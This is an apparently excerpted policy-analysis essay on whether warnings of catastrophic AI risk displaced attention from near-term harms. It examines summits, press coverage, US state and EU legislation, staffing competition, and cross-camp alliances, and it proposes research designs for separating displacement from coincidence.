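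*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) offers a small further clue from the American press. It reports that misinformation received similar coverage in left-leaning outlets (21.6 percent of articles) and right-leaning ones (20.8 percent). The right-leaning outlets focused on extinction and loss of control when they wrote about AI's dangerous capabilities, but this did not noticeably reduce their coverage of misinformation.

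To measure a change in news coverage, researchers need a count from before the warnings. Vicsek and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, provide one based on 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal in the year before generative AI took off. This coverage emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. Applying the same method to 2023 and 2024 would show whether the number of stories about current effects fell, or only their share.

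### Summits and international bodies

The clearest case of catastrophe dominating an agenda is the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk concerned extreme dangers, such as misuse and loss of control. The fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle the wider social harms. Swoboda and colleagues think this focus is natural, just as climate summits concentrate on global warming rather than local air pollution. The comparison is only partly convincing, because some of the social harms are international too. Deepfakes cross borders easily, and many of the workers who label data for American companies live in Kenya or the Philippines.

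Later summits did not keep this emphasis. France called its February 2025 summit in Paris the AI Action Summit and gave it five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. India called its February 2026 summit in Delhi the AI Impact Summit and organised it around people, planet and progress. One of its seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI and another with inclusion.

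When fear of catastrophe left the agenda, near-term concerns, particularly jobs and inclusion, gained some attention, but commerce gained more. President Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI, and no comparable sum went to people whom AI had harmed. This suggests that fear of catastrophe was not the main obstacle to action on near-term harms. Investment and national rivalry compete with both concerns for a government's attention.

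Other international work never gave catastrophe such prominence. Tucker (2025), in *WHO and artificial intelligence*, analysed eight documents in which the World Health Organization tried to anticipate new technology. Mentions of superintelligence and existential risk were rare and appeared only in introductions, where they helped justify the urgency of the exercise. The main text dealt with practical problems such as poor data, bias and unequal access. Here, dramatic language may have helped win attention for ordinary problems. However, six of the eight documents came out before 2023, so they provide little evidence of the effect of that year's warnings.

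*Mind the Gap!* criticizes the major international reports on AI safety for concentrating on control and extinction and largely neglecting bias. That criticism is harsh on the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. Its 2025 edition discusses bias and loss of control in the same chapter, as two ways AI can malfunction.

### Legislation

Governments took up AI ethics before they took up catastrophic risk. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, write that the AI ethics movement has had "unusual success" in getting policymakers' attention, and that government documents on AI very commonly contain large sections on ethics. But a section in a strategy document commits a government to little, so binding laws are a better test.

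California offers mixed evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe divert lawmaking. In September 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the catastrophic-risk bill, saying it might burden the state's companies and that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that could be just as disruptive. He signed bills on deepfakes that year, which shows that laws on near-term harms could pass even when the catastrophic-risk bill failed. But legislators had spent months amending SB 1047, and some of that time might otherwise have gone to other bills.

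In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law on catastrophic risk than the bill he had vetoed the year before. It makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. In the same session, he signed rules for companion chatbots, including how they must respond to users who talk about suicide. But he vetoed the "No Robo Bosses" bill, which would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. He said its rules for employers were too broad, and it is not obvious that workers would have fared better without SB 53.

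Other states have followed California in legislating on catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). These laws apply to only a few companies, so regulators still have plenty of capacity for other work, but the laws do nothing for workers dismissed by software.

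Congress has done more about near-term harms than about catastrophic risks. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. None of the three major bills on the most advanced AI had become law by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

At first sight, the critics' best case is the European Union's 2026 amendment to its AI Act, which delayed protections against near-term harms but left those against catastrophe in force. The Act's "high-risk" systems are mostly ordinary ones that can do serious harm to individuals, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses loans or helps the police. Their rules were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the amendment moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National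 Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties for general-purpose models, which include the Act's provisions on catastrophic risk, had started in August 2025.

Fear of catastrophe does not appear among the public arguments for the delay, and people who feared rogue AI had little to gain from giving banks more time. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause because they found the rules unclear and feared falling behind foreign competitors. They wanted to delay the duties for general-purpose models too. The European Commission also said that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. Civil-rights groups opposed the postponement.

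Warnings of catastrophe may still have influenced lawmaking indirectly. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, and the dispute nearly stopped the whole Act. It took up time that negotiators could have spent making the high-risk rules clearer. But commercial interest in models like ChatGPT drove the dispute at least as much as fear of extinction did.

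The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into nude images. The ban started on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). Legislators added it after a scandal in January over sexualised pictures of women and children that users had made with the chatbot Grok. They acted quickly on a near-term harm that had visible victims and that few businesses defended, but they postponed rules that many businesses wanted to avoid and that addressed less visible harms.

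### Competition for staff and priorities

The most plausible competition is for skilled people. Coefficient says its main constraint is staff time, not money, and it encourages its grantees to offer higher salaries. In autumn 2026 the organisation that runs Jaan Tallinn's grant rounds advertised engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000 a year, according to Manifund. One of Humanity AI's $500,000 grants would pay two such engineers for a year at the lower figure and only one at the higher. An ethics group that wants to audit a model needs similar skills, so rich safety funders could make its work more expensive without diverting any of its funding. But AI companies pay more than either, and would probably compete for the same people even if the safety funders disappeared.

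In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The government explicitly put one near-term harm, bias, below catastrophic risk. But the institute's new priorities also included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are near-term harms too. The change came days after Vance's speech in Paris, when concern about bias was becoming politically awkward in Washington, so diplomacy probably explains part of the change.

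### Alliances between the camps

The two camps have also helped each other. One sponsor of SB 1047, a bill about catastrophe, was Encode Justice, a youth group that began in 2020 by campaigning against a plan to replace cash bail in California with algorithms that assess defendants' risk. The group kept this standard AI ethics concern when it took up catastrophic risk. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, also supported the bill, although its members' immediate concern was studios copying their faces and voices.

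In 2025 a larger alliance of child-safety campaigners, unions, civil-rights groups and people worried about catastrophe opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The proposal threatened laws on deepfakes and discrimination as well as future laws on dangerous models, so each group's opposition also helped protect the laws the others cared about. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Stix and Maas had hoped for agreements of this kind.

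### How to tell displacement from coincidence

Nearly all this evidence, like the polling trends, is correlational. To identify the cause, a researcher would need to compare similar places where people heard different amounts of warning.

Comparing American states could help show whether bills on catastrophic risk displace laws on near-term AI harms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten legislatures take up a catastrophic-risk bill and their average number of new laws on near-term harms rises from three to five. If the average in ten similar states without such a bill rises from three to six, the bill seems to have prevented one law per state, even though the number went up. If it rises only from three to four, the bill seems to have helped. The states would have to be alike in other ways, which is difficult to arrange because a state with many AI companies and energetic legislators is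 likely to produce more bills of both kinds.

A foundation's most useful records for detecting diversion would be those of the applications it rejected. If a funder turned down an audit of welfare software and cited a new priority on catastrophic risk, that would be direct evidence of diversion. Very few foundations publish such records.

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 is an imperfect test of this, because it cut off a source of funding for AI safety for reasons unrelated to the merits of the work. If that funding had been drawing staff away from AI ethics, ethics groups should have found it easier to hire over the following months. But ChatGPT came out less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and hiring soon rose across the field, which makes any effect of the lost funding hard to isolate.
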